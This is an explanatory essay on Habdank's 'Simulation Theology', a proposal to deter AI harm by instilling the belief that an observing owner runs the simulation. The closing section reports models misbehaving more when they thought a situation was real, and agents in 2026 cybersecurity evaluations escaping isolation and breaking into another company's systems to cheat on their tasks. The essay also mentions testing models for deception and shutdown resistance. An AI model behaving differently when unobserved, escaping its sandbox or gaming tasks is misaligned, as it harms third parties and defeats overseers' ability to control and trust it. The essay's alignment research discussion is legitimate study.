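Habdank proposes giving an AI the belief that it is in a simulation in advance. His "Simulation Theology" draws an analogy with robotics, where engineers train a robot's control program in thousands of simulated bodies before putting it into a real one. In this worldview, a being in base reality uses human lives as training data for a mind that it will later put to work. The AI isn't part of that mind and has no way out, so it stops existing if the simulation ends. Harming, coercing or standardising people spoils the data and might lead the being to end the simulation. The AI can't hide its actions from the being and doesn't know how much harm the being will tolerate.

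Habdank gives a condition for when this should deter the AI. Let *p* be its credence in the worldview, *q* the probability that a harmful plan would make the being intervene or end the simulation, *L* the value the AI places on the simulation continuing and *G* what it expects to gain from the plan. The plan is irrational if

*pqL* > *G*

With *p* at 1% and *q* at 10%, *L* must be more than 1,000 times *G*. Since *L* includes everything that depends on the world continuing, Habdank thinks even moderate credence might be enough.

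To apply the condition, the AI would also have to subtract from *pq* the danger from owners who want the opposite. Habdank acknowledges that people have drawn very different advice from the idea of a simulator, citing Hanson's. But he chose the being's purpose because it would make an AI behave well, and he says the analogy with robots is no evidence that our world works this way.

Habdank's plan to be honest with the AI limits how high *p*, its credence in the worldview, can be. He wants to tell the AI that people constructed the worldview to influence it and that nobody knows whether the worldview is true. An AI that reasons well will notice that people would have had the same motive either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so hearing the story shouldn't change the AI's credence. That credence is probably very low, because the story makes so many specific claims about the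 owner. Habdank accepts that an AI that doesn't believe the worldview at all won't be deterred, and he hopes that it will come to value human flourishing for its own sake.

His safeguard against impostors could also help against other simulator threats. Because the being doesn't yet know what the training will produce, nobody inside the simulation can claim to know its detailed intentions. The AI may change its beliefs in response to a message that seems to come from the being, but must not treat the message as permission for an act it would otherwise have rejected. An AI that followed this rule could refuse to hurt anyone on the orders of the stranger in the street, however seriously it took him.

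Habdank also proposes experiments in which researchers would train separate versions of one model on the full worldview, on single parts of it such as the all-seeing observer, on an equally elaborate story with no moral content, and on the same rules of conduct without any story. They would then compare how often each version deceived people, broke rules covertly or resisted shutdown. Habdank says we should prefer the rules alone if they work as well as the worldview. The first stage would need no training, only different instructions to existing models. His paper reports no results from these experiments, so the claim that the worldview would improve an AI's behaviour is still a guess.

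Some evidence suggests that language models act differently when they think a situation is artificial. In studies that Habdank summarises, one model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real, and other researchers found that awareness of being evaluated reduced covert rule-breaking. These results suggest that believing it is observed can restrain a model. But in 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and broke into another company's systems, largely to cheat on their tasks. Investigators found that agents had joined in despite recognising that the activity was unethical. Being in a test evidently didn't restrain them, and the test itself may have given them a reason to cheat. This evidence all comes from tests run by a model's own developers, so it is a poor guide to how a model would behave if it believed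 that its whole world had an owner.
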